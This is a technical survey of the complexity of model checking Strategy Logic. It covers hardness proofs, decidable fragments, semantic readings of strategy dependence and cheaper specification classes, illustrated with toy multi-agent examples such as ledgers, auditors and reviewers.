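On the left side of ↔, the agent switches to x_r at step 0. x_r plays "false", so p is false at the next step. On the right side, the agent follows x for one step and then switches to x_q, which plays "false" at step 1. So p is false there too, and the two sides agree. At step 1, x_r plays "true" and x_q plays "true" one step later, so the two sides agree again. The actions that the strategies prescribe for histories off the background run don't affect the formula.

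If x plays something else, the background run is different but the argument is the same, so the first quantifier could also be ∃x. Mogavero and colleagues choose the first quantifier to match the next one, so that the SL sentence has exactly as many alternations as the QPTL sentence, in this case one.

Since the translation is short and works for every QPTL sentence, a fast checker for SL would also decide QPTL quickly. Checking SL sentences with k alternations is therefore k-EXPSPACE-hard. This nearly matches the upper bound, because a computation that uses a tower of k exponentials of memory can take a tower of k + 1 exponentials of time. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the tower comes directly from the step that negates tree automata or makes them nondeterministic.

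### The hardness is in the formula

The system in this proof has two states and four transitions, however long the formula becomes. It has only one agent, so it contains no coalitions, opponents, simultaneous moves or strategies shared between agents. Simplifying the model, the usual remedy when model checking takes too long, therefore cannot remove the worst case. Chatterjee and colleagues also point to a different proof of hardness that does not need strategy bindings.

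The proof needs a formula in which the agent leaves the background run at every step, each time with a strategy quantified at the start of the formula. None of the four requirements for a deployment has this form. The guarantee, for instance, fixes every agent's strategy once and then describes a single run.

### What the tower predicts for one formula

A tower of twos grows as follows:

| Height | Value |
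|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits |

For height 6, the number of steps has so many digits that the digit count is itself a 19,728-digit number. No computer could carry out that many steps, but checking a formula with five or six alternations may still be possible.

The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because a lower bound of this kind describes how memory use grows over an infinite family of formulas. For any checker, there are arbitrarily long formulas on which it needs the stated amount of memory. But the theorem doesn't give the length at which this starts, and it doesn't imply that every formula of a given length is hard. A checker could store the right answers for all formulas of up to a hundred symbols on the two-state system and return them immediately, and the theorem would still hold.

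A single formula checked on a single system has a fixed "yes" or "no" answer, and the time needed to find it depends on the formula and the method. The formula above took a few lines to translate. Its one alternation could require two exponential conversions, but only if the intermediate automata reach their maximum size. The upper bound doesn't reliably predict the time either, because it assumes the automata always reach that size.

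Mogavero and colleagues hoped that SL would be usable in practice despite its non-elementary complexity. They compared it with monadic second-order logic, an older language that people have used to verify systems even though its complexity is also non-elementary. The comparison makes practical use plausible, but it doesn't measure how SL checkers perform. The lower bound does rule out a checker that is guaranteed to run reasonably fast on every SL formula.

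### The 2010 algorithm

The first paper on SL, by Mogavero, Murano and Vardi in 2010, gave a model-checking algorithm that ran in 2EXPTIME and did not include the non-elementary lower bound. That running time would have made SL no harder to check than ATL*, even though SL is far more expressive.

Mogavero and colleagues corrected this in a short note in their later paper. The 2010 procedure works only for the one-goal fragment, SL[1G], in which each block of quantifiers governs a single goal. For this fragment, a checker can choose actions node by node instead of choosing whole strategies, which avoids the repeated conversions. For full SL, they replaced the claim with the non-elementary lower bound. They say the inventors of a related extension of ATL* inspired the proof by sending them a similar argument for their own logic. Chatterjee and colleagues recall that there was "some confusion"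 about the complexity at the time. Descriptions of SL as a 2EXPTIME logic that rely on the 2010 paper are therefore correct only for SL[1G].

### Nested goals and Boolean goals

Full SL lets quantifiers, bindings and temporal operators mix freely, which raises the question of whether a more restricted language would be easier to check. Two fragments lie between SL[1G] and full SL. The nested-goal fragment SL[NG] still allows goals inside temporal operators and inside other goals. In the Boolean-goal fragment SL[BG], a block of quantifiers governs separate goals joined by "and", "or" and "not". The Nash equilibrium formula belongs to SL[BG].

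Model checking SL[NG] is no easier than model checking full SL in the worst case. QPTL is already hard for sentences in which all the quantifiers come first, and Mogavero and colleagues observe that their translation turns such sentences into SL[NG]. Checking SL[NG] with k alternations is therefore k-EXPSPACE-hard, even with a single agent.

The argument does not apply to SL[BG]. In the translated example, the goal (a, x_r) X p is inside the operator G, but a quantifier outside G binds its variable x_r. SL[BG] forbids this. Mogavero and colleagues therefore left the complexity of SL[BG] open, between 2EXPTIME and non-elementary.

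Bouyer and colleagues settled the question in 2015 by showing that model checking SL[BG] is non-elementary too. They also translate QPTL, which they call QLTL, but they have to express "at every step" without putting goals inside G. In their game, one player can stay in a loop for any number of rounds before leaving, and that number represents a time step. For every possible moment of leaving, the formula compares several complete runs that leave the loop at that moment or one round later, instead of following one run and switching strategies at every point.

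The temporal part of the QPTL sentence becomes an automaton that reads infinite rows of truth values. An additional player chooses the automaton's state for each step, and the SL[BG] formula checks three things:

- the chosen states agree with the truth values that the other players have selected;
- each state can follow the one before it;
- the automaton keeps returning to an accepting state, so it accepts the row.

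For the sentence ∀q ∃r G (r ↔ X q), the automaton has eight states.

This proof needs a much more elaborate construction than the one for SL[NG]. A QPTL sentence with n quantifiers requires n + 4 players and three more alternations, and the game includes every state of the automaton. The system therefore grows with the formula, whereas for SL[NG] two states and one agent are always enough. Because the proof also uses simultaneous moves, it does not by itself settle the complexity of the original 2007 logic, in which two players take turns. Mogavero and colleagues had also left that question open.

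| Formulas | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| SL[1G] | 2EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME-hard |
| SL[BG] | (k + 1)-EXPTIME for k alternations | non-elementary if k is unlimited |
| SL[NG] | (k + 1)-EXPTIME for k alternations | k-EXPSPACE-hard for k alternations, even with one agent |
| Full SL | a tower whose height grows with the formula | k-EXPSPACE-hard for k alternations |

### Where the "TOWER-complete" label comes from

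Some papers describe model checking for SL as "TOWER-complete". For example, *Dependences in Strategy Logic* (Gardy, Bouyer and Markey, 2017) uses this label and cites both Mogavero and colleagues and the 2015 paper. The label comes from the 2015 paper. Mogavero and colleagues instead state their results in terms of k-EXPSPACE and non-elementary time.

TOWER usually means the class of problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of exponentials whose height may grow with the input, at an elementary rate. Model checking for SL is TOWER-complete under this definition. The upper bound of Mogavero and colleagues places it in the class, and the translation from QPTL, which is itself TOWER-complete, shows that it is as hard as any problem there. Bouyer and colleagues misleadingly define TOWER as the union of the classes k-EXPTIME for all k. Each problem in that union has a tower of fixed height,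 so the union is the class of elementary problems, which does not include model checking for SL.

### Satisfiability is a different problem

Model checking starts from a given system. The satisfiability problem for SL is to decide whether there is a system in which a given sentence is true. Before building anything, an operator might want to check in this way whether a list of requirements contradicts itself.

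No algorithm can decide, for every SL sentence, whether some system satisfies it. *A Decidable Fragment of Strategy Logic* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2012) calls this satisfiability problem "highly undecidable". It is Σ¹₁-hard, which makes it harder than deciding whether a computer program ever halts. No procedure is even guaranteed to eventually confirm every "yes" answer.

Model checking is decidable for all of SL, even though satisfiability is not. The use of QPTL in the hardness proof is consistent with this, because satisfiability for QPTL is decidable, though non-elementary. For SL[1G], Mogavero and colleagues show that satisfiability is also decidable, in 2EXPTIME, so a program can always determine whether a set of one-goal requirements is consistent.

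## What may one agent's strategy depend on?

In the original ledger, with one auditor, the following sentence is true in "running":

∃w ∀z ∃y (worker, w)(auditor, y)(outsider, z) F done.

It means that there is a worker strategy such that, for every strategy of the outside agent, there is an auditor strategy that gets the work done. Like the response requirement, it is true because the worker goes at once and y matches its first check to z.

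All three agents act at the same moment, so the deployed auditor has to pick a ledger before it can see where the outside agent writes. A model checker's answer of "true" is correct, but it gives the operator no reason to expect that the work will get done. Moving y in front of z, with the same system, goal and bindings, turns the sentence into the guarantee ∃w ∃y ∀z, which is false.

### Quantifiers turn simultaneous moves into turns

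Chatterjee and colleagues explain in their 2026 note why this happens. If two players act simultaneously and we quantify over player 1's deterministic strategies, the result is equivalent to a turn-based game in which player 1 picks an action and player 2 then picks one knowing what player 1 did. The positions of the new game are the old states and every pair of a state and an action of player 1.

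With three agents, each round has three turns, which the sentence above puts in the order worker, outside agent, auditor. The state "running" becomes seven positions: one where the worker chooses, two where the outside agent chooses, and four where the auditor chooses, knowing both other actions. The guarantee ∃w ∃y ∀z also gives seven positions, with the outside agent and the auditor swapped. Neither game has a position where two agents choose without knowing each other's actions. The concurrent game structure describes simultaneous actions, but the order of the quantifiers determines which actions each agent knows when it chooses.

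For a single goal, a specification can avoid the problem by putting the team's strategies first. This order is cautious because it gives the team no advance knowledge of anyone's move. To check whether the outside agent can prevent the work, the specification should put z first instead, as in ∃z ∀w ∀y (…) G ¬done. Both sentences are false in the ledger.

### Dependence maps

Even when agents take turns, a sentence that starts with ∀x ∃y leaves open how much of x the strategy y may depend on. A strategy gives an action for every history, including histories that never occur. If y may depend on all of x, y's current action may depend on what x would have done in a history that never occurred.

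Mogavero and colleagues introduced dependence maps to make this precise. They adapted an idea from first-order logic, where "for all x there is a y with R(x, y)" is true exactly if there is a function f such that R(x, f(x)) holds for every x. In SL, a dependence map takes one strategy for each "for all" variable and returns one for each "there exists" variable. A sentence is true if some permitted map makes the rest of the formula true for every choice of input strategies.

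The readings differ in which maps they permit. Let w be a choice of strategies for all the "for all" variables, and let θ(w)(y)(h) be the action that y then takes at history h. Each reading requires that θ(w)(y)(h) = θ(w′)(y)(h) whenever w and w′ agree on certain actions:

| Reading | What the action of y at history h may depend on |
|---|---|
| Classic | everything that "for all" strategies quantified before y do, at any history |
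| Behavioural | what "for all" strategies quantified before y do at h and at earlier points of h |
| Timeline | the same as behavioural, and also what "for all" strategies quantified after y do at earlier points of h, but not at h itself |

The classic reading is the ordinary meaning of SL. Mogavero and colleagues also defined the behavioural reading, which they called "elementary". Gardy and colleagues added the timeline reading because they thought the behavioural one failed to do what it was meant to do, which was to let a strategy depend on anything that had happened along the current history. Under the behavioural reading, a strategy cannot depend on the past moves of agents whose quantifiers come later in the formula.

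Any map that satisfies the behavioural condition also satisfies the other two, so a sentence that is true under the behavioural reading is true under all three. There is no such relation between the classic and timeline readings.

All three readings let y's choice at h depend on what an earlier-quantified x does at h, in the current round, so none of them solves the problem of simultaneous moves. The map "check whichever ledger z is writing to now" satisfies even the behavioural condition, so the sentence about the auditor stays true. That sentence also has only one goal, and the three readings always agree on one-goal sentences.

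### Two reviewers and a dispatcher

Gardy and colleagues use a small game with turns to separate the readings. With roles added, it works as follows. A dispatcher sends a case to reviewer 1 or reviewer 2. Whoever receives it accepts or rejects it, and the verdict is final. Let D(u) stand for the bindings (dispatcher, u)(reviewer 1, y)(reviewer 2, z). The sentence is

∀y ∃z ∀u ∀v (D(u) F accepted ∨ D(v) F rejected).

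The bracketed part is false only if the case is rejected under dispatch u and accepted under dispatch v. So the sentence requires that, for every rule reviewer 1 might follow, reviewer 2 has a rule that makes the verdict the same whatever the dispatcher does.

Under the **classic** semantics, the formula is true because reviewer 2 can copy reviewer 1. Strategy z accepts the case if y would accept it and rejects it if y would reject it, so all dispatches lead to the same verdict.

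The formula is false under the behavioural reading. When the case is with reviewer 2, the current history is "start, desk 2". What reviewer 1 would have done belongs to a different history, "start, desk 1", so z can't depend on it and must give the same verdict whether reviewer 1 would accept or reject. If z accepts, both goals fail when y rejects, u sends the case to reviewer 1 and v sends it to reviewer 2, because u then leads to rejection and v to acceptance. If z rejects, the same outcomes follow when y accepts, u sends the case to reviewer 2 and v sends it to reviewer 1.

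**The formula is true under the timeline semantics.** Now z may also use what u and v did at the start. If u sends the case to reviewer 2, z accepts, and the first goal holds. If u sends it to reviewer 1, z rejects, and the second goal holds if v sends the case to reviewer 2. If v also sends it to reviewer 1, both runs end with y's decision, so one of the two goals holds.

Gardy and colleagues argue that the timeline reading suits many applications, because strategies depend on what could be observed. In this game, though, the map uses information that reviewer 2 could not observe. The dispatcher follows only one of the strategies u and v in any actual run. A reviewer with a case on the desk knows that it has arrived, but not which strategy the dispatcher is following. Under the timeline map, the reviewer accepts the case for some pairs of dispatches and rejects it for others, so the map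 does not provide a single rule that makes the verdict independent of the dispatcher. The timeline reading can leak information in this way when a formula compares several runs.

The leak can also make a sentence true under the timeline reading when it is false in the ordinary sense. Gardy and colleagues show this with a variant in which one reviewer covers both desks:

∃y ∀u ∃v ((dispatcher, u)(reviewer, y) F accepted ∧ (dispatcher, v)(reviewer, y) F rejected).

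Under the classic reading, y has to accept at both desks, because u could choose either one. No v can then lead to a rejection, so the sentence is false. Under the timeline reading, y may depend on which desk u chooses. It can accept there and reject at the other desk, and v can send the case to the other desk, so the sentence is true. A checker that uses the timeline reading can therefore report success for a requirement that no fixed reviewer strategy meets.

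### When a sentence and its negation both fail

The negation of the sentence about two reviewers is

∃y ∀z ∃u ∃v (D(u) F rejected ∧ D(v) F accepted),

since every case ends in one verdict or the other. It means that reviewer 1 has a rule such that, whatever reviewer 2 does, different dispatches can lead to different verdicts. This is false under all three readings. Under the classic and behavioural readings, y comes first and depends on nothing, so reviewer 2 may happen to follow the same rule. The timeline reading lets y use earlier moves, but y still does not know which verdict z gives.

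Under the behavioural reading, both the sentence and its negation are false, because reviewer 2 cannot guarantee a match with reviewer 1 and reviewer 1 cannot guarantee avoiding one. Gardy and colleagues point out that this was already possible in the earlier work on behavioural strategies, although nobody had formally identified it.

The timeline reading has the same problem, as another of their examples shows. A single agent takes route A or route B and then either achieves p or does not. The sentence is

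∀x ∃y ((agent, y) F B ∧ ((agent, x) F p ↔ (agent, y) F p)).

The sentence requires that for every plan x there is a plan y that takes route B and has the same result. This is true under the classic reading, because y can take route B and copy the result of x. But if x takes route A, it makes its final choice at a history that y never visits. Under the behavioural and timeline readings, y cannot use that choice, so the sentence is false.

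The negation requires a plan x such that every y either avoids route B or has a different result. Under the timeline reading, x may depend on y's first move but not on its second. Whatever x does second, some y takes route B and has the same result. So the negation is false too.

| Sentence | Classic | Behavioural | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | true | false | true |
| Its negation | false | false | false |
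| One reviewer at both desks | false | false | true |
| Its negation | true | false | false |
| Two routes | true | false | false |
| Its negation | false | false | false |

Restricting what a strategy may depend on changes the meaning of "not satisfied". Under the classic reading, exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true. So if a checker finds that a guarantee fails, its negation is true, and the strategies that make the negation true show how the other side can break the guarantee. Under the restricted readings, "not satisfied" means only that no permitted dependence map exists. An attacker may therefore have no strategy for breaking the guarantee, and the checker may have no counterexample to print.

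An operator who uses a restricted reading therefore has to check the negation separately. The sentence may hold, its negation may hold, or neither may. Gardy and colleagues prove that the two can never both hold, so a "yes" to either check means the answer to the other is "no".

The restricted readings also affect nested sentences. Under the classic reading, a model checker can safely replace a complete subformula φ with a label marking the states where φ holds. Under the restricted readings, a state without that label need not satisfy ¬φ, so replacing φ with a label can give a different result from replacing ¬φ with one. Gardy and colleagues exclude nesting from their fragments for this reason.

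### A correction about conjunctions of goals

In 2013, Mogavero, Murano and Sauro claimed that the classic and behavioural readings also agree on two fragments larger than SL[1G]. These are SL[CG], where the goals under a block of quantifiers are joined only by "and", and SL[DG], where they are joined only by "or". If the claim were right, a checker could choose actions one history at a time for these fragments too, without changing what the formulas mean.

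Gardy and colleagues showed that the claim is wrong for both. The sentence about two reviewers joins its goals by "or", and it is true under the classic reading but false under the behavioural one. A similar sentence works for "and":

∀y ∃z ∃u ∃v (D(u) F accepted ∧ D(v) F rejected).

This requires that reviewer 2 can disagree with reviewer 1, so that the dispatcher can obtain either verdict. Under the classic reading, z can be chosen to do the opposite of y, so the sentence is true. Under the behavioural reading, z cannot depend on what y would do at the other desk, so disagreement is not guaranteed.

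Gardy and colleagues also found the source of the error. The 2013 proof turned the question into a game between two players. One picks the actions for all the "exists" strategies, and the other picks the actions for all the "for all" strategies. Within each round, the players pick actions in the order of the quantifiers. This prevents a strategy from using moves at histories that never occur. But the first player sees everything that happened in earlier rounds, including the moves of strategies quantified later, and the behavioural reading does not allow this.

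With a single goal, the additional information is harmless. The goal becomes a parity condition, the kind of condition on recurring ranks that tree automata use, and the winner of a parity game always has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position. With several goals, the runs may separate, and past moves then carry information about which runs have gone where. The game fits the timeline reading better than the behavioural one, so a fast algorithm based on it does not automatically give the right answer under the classic reading.

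### The fragment SL[EG]

Gardy and colleagues then looked for the largest fragment of SL[BG] in which negation works properly under the timeline reading, and called it SL[EG]. Each formula in SL[EG] has one block of quantifiers followed by a combination of goals, and the fragment restricts how those goals may be combined.

With n goals, any choice of strategies gives a list of n bits, 1 for each goal that holds and 0 for each that fails. A combination of goals is a set of accepted lists. For "goal 1 and goal 2", the only accepted list is (1, 1). For "goal 1 or goal 2", the accepted lists are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

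The set of accepted lists has to be semi-stable. This means that for any two accepted lists f and g, and any division of the goals into two groups, at least one of two hybrid lists must also be accepted. One hybrid follows f on the first group and g on the second, and the other does the reverse.

Conjunctions and disjunctions of any length pass this test, and so does "at least two of these three goals hold". For two goals, only two combinations fail it. One is "exactly one of them holds", because (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy it but their hybrids (1, 1) and (0, 0) do not. The other is "both or neither", which is why the sentence about two routes lies outside SL[EG].

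The test also rules out the usual formula for a Nash equilibrium. For two agents, it has four goals:

1. agent 1 succeeds after deviating;
2. agent 1 succeeds without deviating;
3. agent 2 succeeds after deviating;
4. agent 2 succeeds without deviating.

The formula accepts a list if goal 1 implies goal 2 and goal 3 implies goal 4, so it accepts (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). If goals 1 and 3 form one group and goals 2 and 4 the other, the hybrids are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The formula rejects both, because agent 1 gains by deviating in the first and agent 2 gains by deviating in the second.

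Rewriting the formula can avoid this. Gardy and colleagues observe that an equilibrium exists if one exists for some division of the agents into winners and losers. For each division, it is enough to require that the winners achieve their goals under the proposed strategies and that no loser achieves its goal by deviating. Each such conjunction belongs to SL[EG], but n agents can be divided in 2ⁿ ways, so ten agents need 1,024 sentences.

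For every sentence of SL[EG], either it or its negation is true under the timeline reading, but not both. Model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL*, however many quantifier alternations the sentence has. The algorithm follows the runs of all the goals together until they separate. For each state and each group of goals whose runs are still together, it solves turn-based games to find the best combination of results that the "exists" side can still secure. "Best" is well defined because semi-stability makes any two partial results comparable.

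The fragment cannot be made larger without losing this property. For every set of lists that is not semi-stable, Gardy and colleagues construct a game in which some sentence and its negation both fail. In a 2017 version of their paper, they wrote that they did not know whether model checking for all of SL[BG] is decidable under the timeline reading. In the 2020 version, they still list decidability and complexity as future work.

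The algorithm is faster because it uses the timeline reading, which can give a different answer from the classic one. The sentence about one reviewer at both desks is a conjunction of two goals, so it belongs to SL[EG], and it is true under the timeline reading but false under the classic one. An operator who needs the classic answer therefore cannot rely on the faster algorithm.

### What a strategy remembers from before it is in use

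SL creates another ambiguity by separating quantifiers from bindings. A formula may introduce a strategy at the start and bind it to an agent only later, inside a temporal operator. The strategy's memory may or may not include the events in between.

In the ledger example, suppose x is the list of checks 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. The worker pauses at the first step, and the auditor switches to x at the second. If earlier events count, the auditor starts at the second entry in the list and checks ledger 2. Otherwise, it starts at the first entry and checks ledger 1.

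In standard SL, every strategy moves forward with time, whether or not an agent is using it. Bouyer, Gardy and Markey (2016), in *On the semantics of Strategy Logic*, studied the alternative, in which a strategy moves forward only once an agent is using it. This matches the intuition that agents can use the same strategy at different moments. To their surprise, this semantics makes model checking undecidable.

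The difference matters for recovery procedures. Suppose a specification requires a strategy x such that, at any point of a run, switching agent a to x leads back to a safe state:

∃x … G (a, x) F safe.

In standard SL, x can depend on the whole history up to the switch, so it can give a different plan for each way of getting into trouble. This suits a replacement agent that can read its predecessor's full log. If the replacement starts with no record, the operator needs one plan that works from a fresh start, and no algorithm can check all sentences that require such a plan. The translation from QPTL also relies on the standard reading, because it uses a different entry of the same strategy at each step.

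The four requirements for a deployment avoid this ambiguity, because each of them binds all its strategies at the start.

### Which reading fits which agents

Gardy and colleagues do not settle which reading suits which situation. That depends on what an agent can know when it acts, and some common arrangements fit none of the three readings exactly.

**Agents that commit in advance.** The classic reading fits when one party fixes a deterministic strategy and others can inspect all of it before they choose their own. A published program that its owner cannot change is an example. Reviewer 2 could then run reviewer 1's program on a case that never reached reviewer 1 and copy the verdict. Without that access, the classic reading lets an agent's strategy depend on choices the agent cannot see. Chatterjee and colleagues call such dependences "nonrealizable", because an agent's current choice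 may depend on a choice that another agent has yet to make.

If all agents share a log of what everyone has done so far, the timeline reading is the closest match to their situation. But it also lets a strategy depend on the current move of an agent quantified earlier. When a formula compares several runs, the strategy can also depend on moves from runs that are not taking place.

Putting the log into the model and keeping the classic reading is safer. In the ledger example, three states replace "running", one for the start, one for "the last write was to ledger 1" and one for "the last write was to ledger 2", so the model grows from three states to five. Histories then contain every past write. Because a strategy may use the whole history, the auditor's strategy can still depend on past writes even if it comes first in the formula. The guarantee ∃w ∃y ∀z remains false, because past writes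 do not determine where the outside agent will write next.

When agents act simultaneously, no reading of ∀z ∃y is safe, because every reading lets y depend on z's current move. The formula should quantify the team's strategies before the outsiders' strategies. If one agent sees another's action before responding, the model should give them separate turns, so that the order of events does not depend on the order of the quantifiers.

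Other logics can state directly that one choice must not depend on another. Gardy and colleagues mention independence-friendly logic, an extension of first-order logic in which a formula can specify that y must not depend on z even though z is quantified first. Its formulas are interpreted using games of imperfect information, where players act without seeing everything the others have done.

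## Which useful specifications are cheaper to check?

Checking all four deployment requirements avoids the tower of exponentials. The guarantee and response formulas have a single goal, and the equilibrium and collusion formulas have a single alternation. Either feature keeps the worst case in 2EXPTIME, the same class as ATL*. Simpler goals or strategies can reduce the complexity further, sometimes to polynomial time.

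### One goal

Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano (2015), in *Verifying and Synthesising Multi-Agent Systems against One-Goal Strategy Logic Specifications*, give a three-step algorithm for SL[1G], the one-goal fragment. Their example is the version of rock-paper-scissors that continues until somebody wins. The formula to check is

∀x ∃y (player 1, x)(player 2, y) G (¬won₁ ∧ ¬won₂).

It requires that for every strategy of player 1, player 2 has a strategy with which nobody ever wins.

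The algorithm first turns the temporal property into a deterministic parity automaton, a finite machine that reads a run one state at a time and always has exactly one next state. Its states have ranks, and it accepts a run by the same rule as a tree automaton. In the example, the automaton has a starting state, a "nobody has won" state with rank 0, and a "somebody has won" state with rank 1. It stays in "nobody has won" while the players keep drawing, and a win moves it permanently to "somebody has won".

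Next, the algorithm builds a game between two new players, Exists and Forall, who choose actions in the order of the quantifiers. While the match is open, Forall picks an action for x, and then Exists picks one for y, having seen Forall's choice. The two actions determine the next state, where a new round begins. The open match has 13 positions: one before any choice, three after Forall's choice and nine after both. Once somebody has won, the players can only idle, so each of the two final states has three positions, which brings the total to 19.

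The last step combines the game with the automaton. The game needs three moves for each step of the run (two choices and a transition), so a counter lets the automaton advance only once every three moves. The result is a parity game with at most 57 positions, which Exists wins if the lowest rank that recurs infinitely often is even. Exists can win by copying Forall every time, so the formula is true. Solving the game also yields a strategy for y, which is to play whatever x plays. A real player 2 could not follow this strategy, because both players choose at the same time. If the formula starts with ∃y ∀x instead, it is false, because Exists has to choose first and Forall can then beat that choice.

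In this method, each quantifier adds one turn to every round, and alternating quantifiers adds nothing more. The double exponential comes from the temporal property, as it does for ATL*. Building a nondeterministic automaton for the property can take one exponential, and making it deterministic can add another. The total time is |S|^(2^O(n)), where |S| is the size of the model and n is the length of the whole formula. Model checking SL[1G] is 2EXPTIME-complete in the formula and P-complete in the model, so the algorithm is optimal in the worst case.

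Choosing actions one history at a time is enough because a theorem by Donald Martin implies that either Exists or Forall has a winning strategy in such a game. Mogavero and colleagues show that if Forall has one, the negation of the sentence is true. Exists would therefore gain nothing from knowing what the other strategies do at histories that never occur.

The form of the temporal property can make a large practical difference. Čermák and colleagues test their method on a scheduler for n processes that must never leave any of them waiting forever:

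∃x ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ (scheduler, x)(process 1, y₁) … (process n, yₙ) ⋀ᵢ G (waitingᵢ → F ¬waitingᵢ).

An automaton for the whole conjunction has to keep track of all the processes together. An improved version of the algorithm builds a separate automaton for each process, which can make the combined game much smaller.

### One alternation

The equilibrium and collusion formulas compare several runs, so they fall outside SL[1G]. They can still be checked in 2EXPTIME because they have only one alternation. Since formulas with one alternation include all of ATL*, no algorithm can improve on that bound in the worst case.

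Chatterjee and colleagues proved in 2007 that model checking the one-alternation fragment is 2EXPTIME-complete for two players who take turns. Unlike the later algorithm by Mogavero and colleagues, theirs has a running time that grows steeply with the size of the model as well as the formula, with one exponential for each alternation.

For two players who take turns, an equilibrium can be found without tree automata. Chatterjee and colleagues consider formulas that combine three conditions: player 1's strategy guarantees ψ₁, player 2's strategy guarantees ψ₂, and the resulting run satisfies ψ₃. For an equilibrium in which player 1 succeeds and player 2 fails, ψ₁ is the negation of player 2's goal, ψ₂ is always true, and ψ₃ is player 1's goal. Three similar formulas cover the other combinations of success and failure.

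To check such a formula, the algorithm

1. finds the states from which player 1 can guarantee ψ₁, and those from which player 2 can guarantee ψ₂;
2. deletes every state that is not in both sets;
3. looks for a single run through the remaining states that satisfies ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃.

Both players then follow this run. If one leaves it, the other switches to the strategy that secures its own guarantee. That strategy is still available because an opponent's move cannot lead out of the states where a guarantee is possible. The argument requires that ψ₁ and ψ₂ do not depend on how a run begins. The algorithm can convert any LTL property into this form by combining the model with an automaton.

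The method therefore solves two ordinary games and searches for one run, instead of searching for equilibrium strategies. The worst case is still 2EXPTIME for arbitrary LTL properties, but if no temporal operator is nested inside another, the whole check takes polynomial time.

The same form also covers secure equilibria, which suit two components that each have their own specification. In such an equilibrium, both components achieve their goals, and each has a strategy ensuring that if the other's deviation makes it fail, the other fails too.

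Restricting the goals also makes equilibria easier to check in more general systems. *On computational tractability for rational verification* (2019) shows that the complexity is much lower when specifications are written in GR(1), a fragment of LTL that can express most requirements of the kind "every request eventually gets an answer". It also shows that when agents maximise their long-run average payoff, polynomial memory or even polynomial time is enough in several settings.

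### Goals with one temporal operator

*Strategy Logic with Simple Goals* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2019) applies ATL's limit of one temporal operator per goal to SL[1G]. The resulting fragment is called SL[SG]. Each goal has the form "next", "until" or "release", which includes "eventually" and "always". Quantifiers may alternate any number of times, and agents may share a strategy. Model checking SL[SG] is P-complete, as it is for ATL.

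The algorithm works backwards over the states, as the ATL algorithm does, but at each step it goes through the quantifiers in order, checking that some action works for each "exists" and that every action works for each "for all".

For the response requirement in the original ledger, ∀z ∃x ∃y (…) F done, the algorithm starts with the set {done}. In "running", whichever ledger the outside agent writes to, the worker can go and the auditor can check that ledger, so the algorithm adds "running" and the answer is yes. For the guarantee ∃x ∃y ∀z, no single pair of actions works against both writes, so the algorithm adds nothing and the answer is no.

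Belardinelli and colleagues use voting to show why long chains of quantifiers are useful. A coercer announces a plan, the voter responds, the coercer acts in private, and a process adds decoy votes to deceive the coercer:

∀c₁ ∃v ∀c₂ ∃d ∀e (…) F (voted as intended ∧ ¬punished).

Here c₁ and c₂ are the public and private parts of the coercer's strategy, v is the voter's strategy, d is the decoy process's and e is the environment's. The formula has four alternations, but checking it takes only polynomial time. However, d comes after c₂, so it may depend on the coercer's current private move, which should be hidden from the decoy process.

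"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the length of the formula and the number of transitions. Belardinelli and colleagues note that the number of transitions may be exponential in the number of agents.

SL[SG] cannot require that a single run satisfy G (request → F grant), because the formula has one temporal operator inside another. Changing the model sometimes helps. For example, to require that a report arrive only after two approvals, the system's operator can add a state variable that counts approvals and check that the system never reaches a state where the report has arrived with fewer than two. This simplifies the formula but adds states to the model. It does not work for goals that have to recur forever, such as G F p, which need SL[1G].

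In *Towards a Model Checking Tool for Strategy Logic with Simple Goals*, Malvone and Stranieri note that a checker for SL[1G] can also process SL[SG] formulas, since SL[SG] is part of SL[1G]. But they find that a dedicated ATL checker uses less time and memory on formulas already in ATL.

### Strategies without memory

Another way to make checking easier is to keep the whole language but allow only simple strategies. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. A finite model has finitely many such strategies, but with 100 states and five actions in each, the number has 70 digits.

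A checker can store a memoryless strategy as a table with one action per state, so it can try all combinations one at a time, storing only one table for each variable and each agent. Once every agent has a table, the run must start repeating after at most |S| steps, so the checker can evaluate the goal by following the run until then. This takes polynomial memory for every SL formula, however many alternations it has, although it may take exponential time. Belardinelli and colleagues list memoryless SL among the variants with a complexity of at least 2EXPTIME, but this search shows that its complexity is lower.

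Considering only memoryless strategies reduces the computation needed because it changes what the formulas mean, but with this new meaning a checker can miss attacks. Suppose an intruder in a lobby can enter room 1 or room 2, each room contains half of a key, and both lead back to the lobby. An intruder with memory can get both halves by visiting one room and then the other. A memoryless intruder makes the same choice every time it is in the lobby, so it never gets both halves. A checker that considers only memoryless strategies would therefore report that the key is safe.

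Deployed language-model agents usually keep a record of their actions, so an operator should not assume that attackers have no memory. Čermák and colleagues also consider memoryless strategies too restrictive, and their algorithm for SL[1G] lets agents use the whole history.

### Short lists of rules

A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules that each pair a condition with an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds, and the last rule's condition is always true. For example, a worker's strategy might be "if the alarm is on, pause; otherwise, go". The logic NatATL extends ATL with a limit on the size of such lists. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k ψ is true if the members of A can guarantee ψ using natural strategies whose conditions contain at most k symbols in total.

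In the ledger example, ⟨⟨worker, auditor⟩⟩^≤2 G ¬missed is true because the worker can follow the single rule "always pause" and the auditor the single rule "always check ledger 1". Each "always" counts as one symbol, so the two strategies together stay within the bound of 2.

Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, summarise the complexity of NatATL model checking:

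| Conditions refer to | Limit k is fixed | Limit k is part of the input |
|---|---|---|
| the current state | in P | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| the history, by means of regular expressions | in Δ₂ᵖ | in PSPACE |

Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine that instantly solves any problem in NP, such as deciding whether a propositional formula can be true. It lies within PSPACE.

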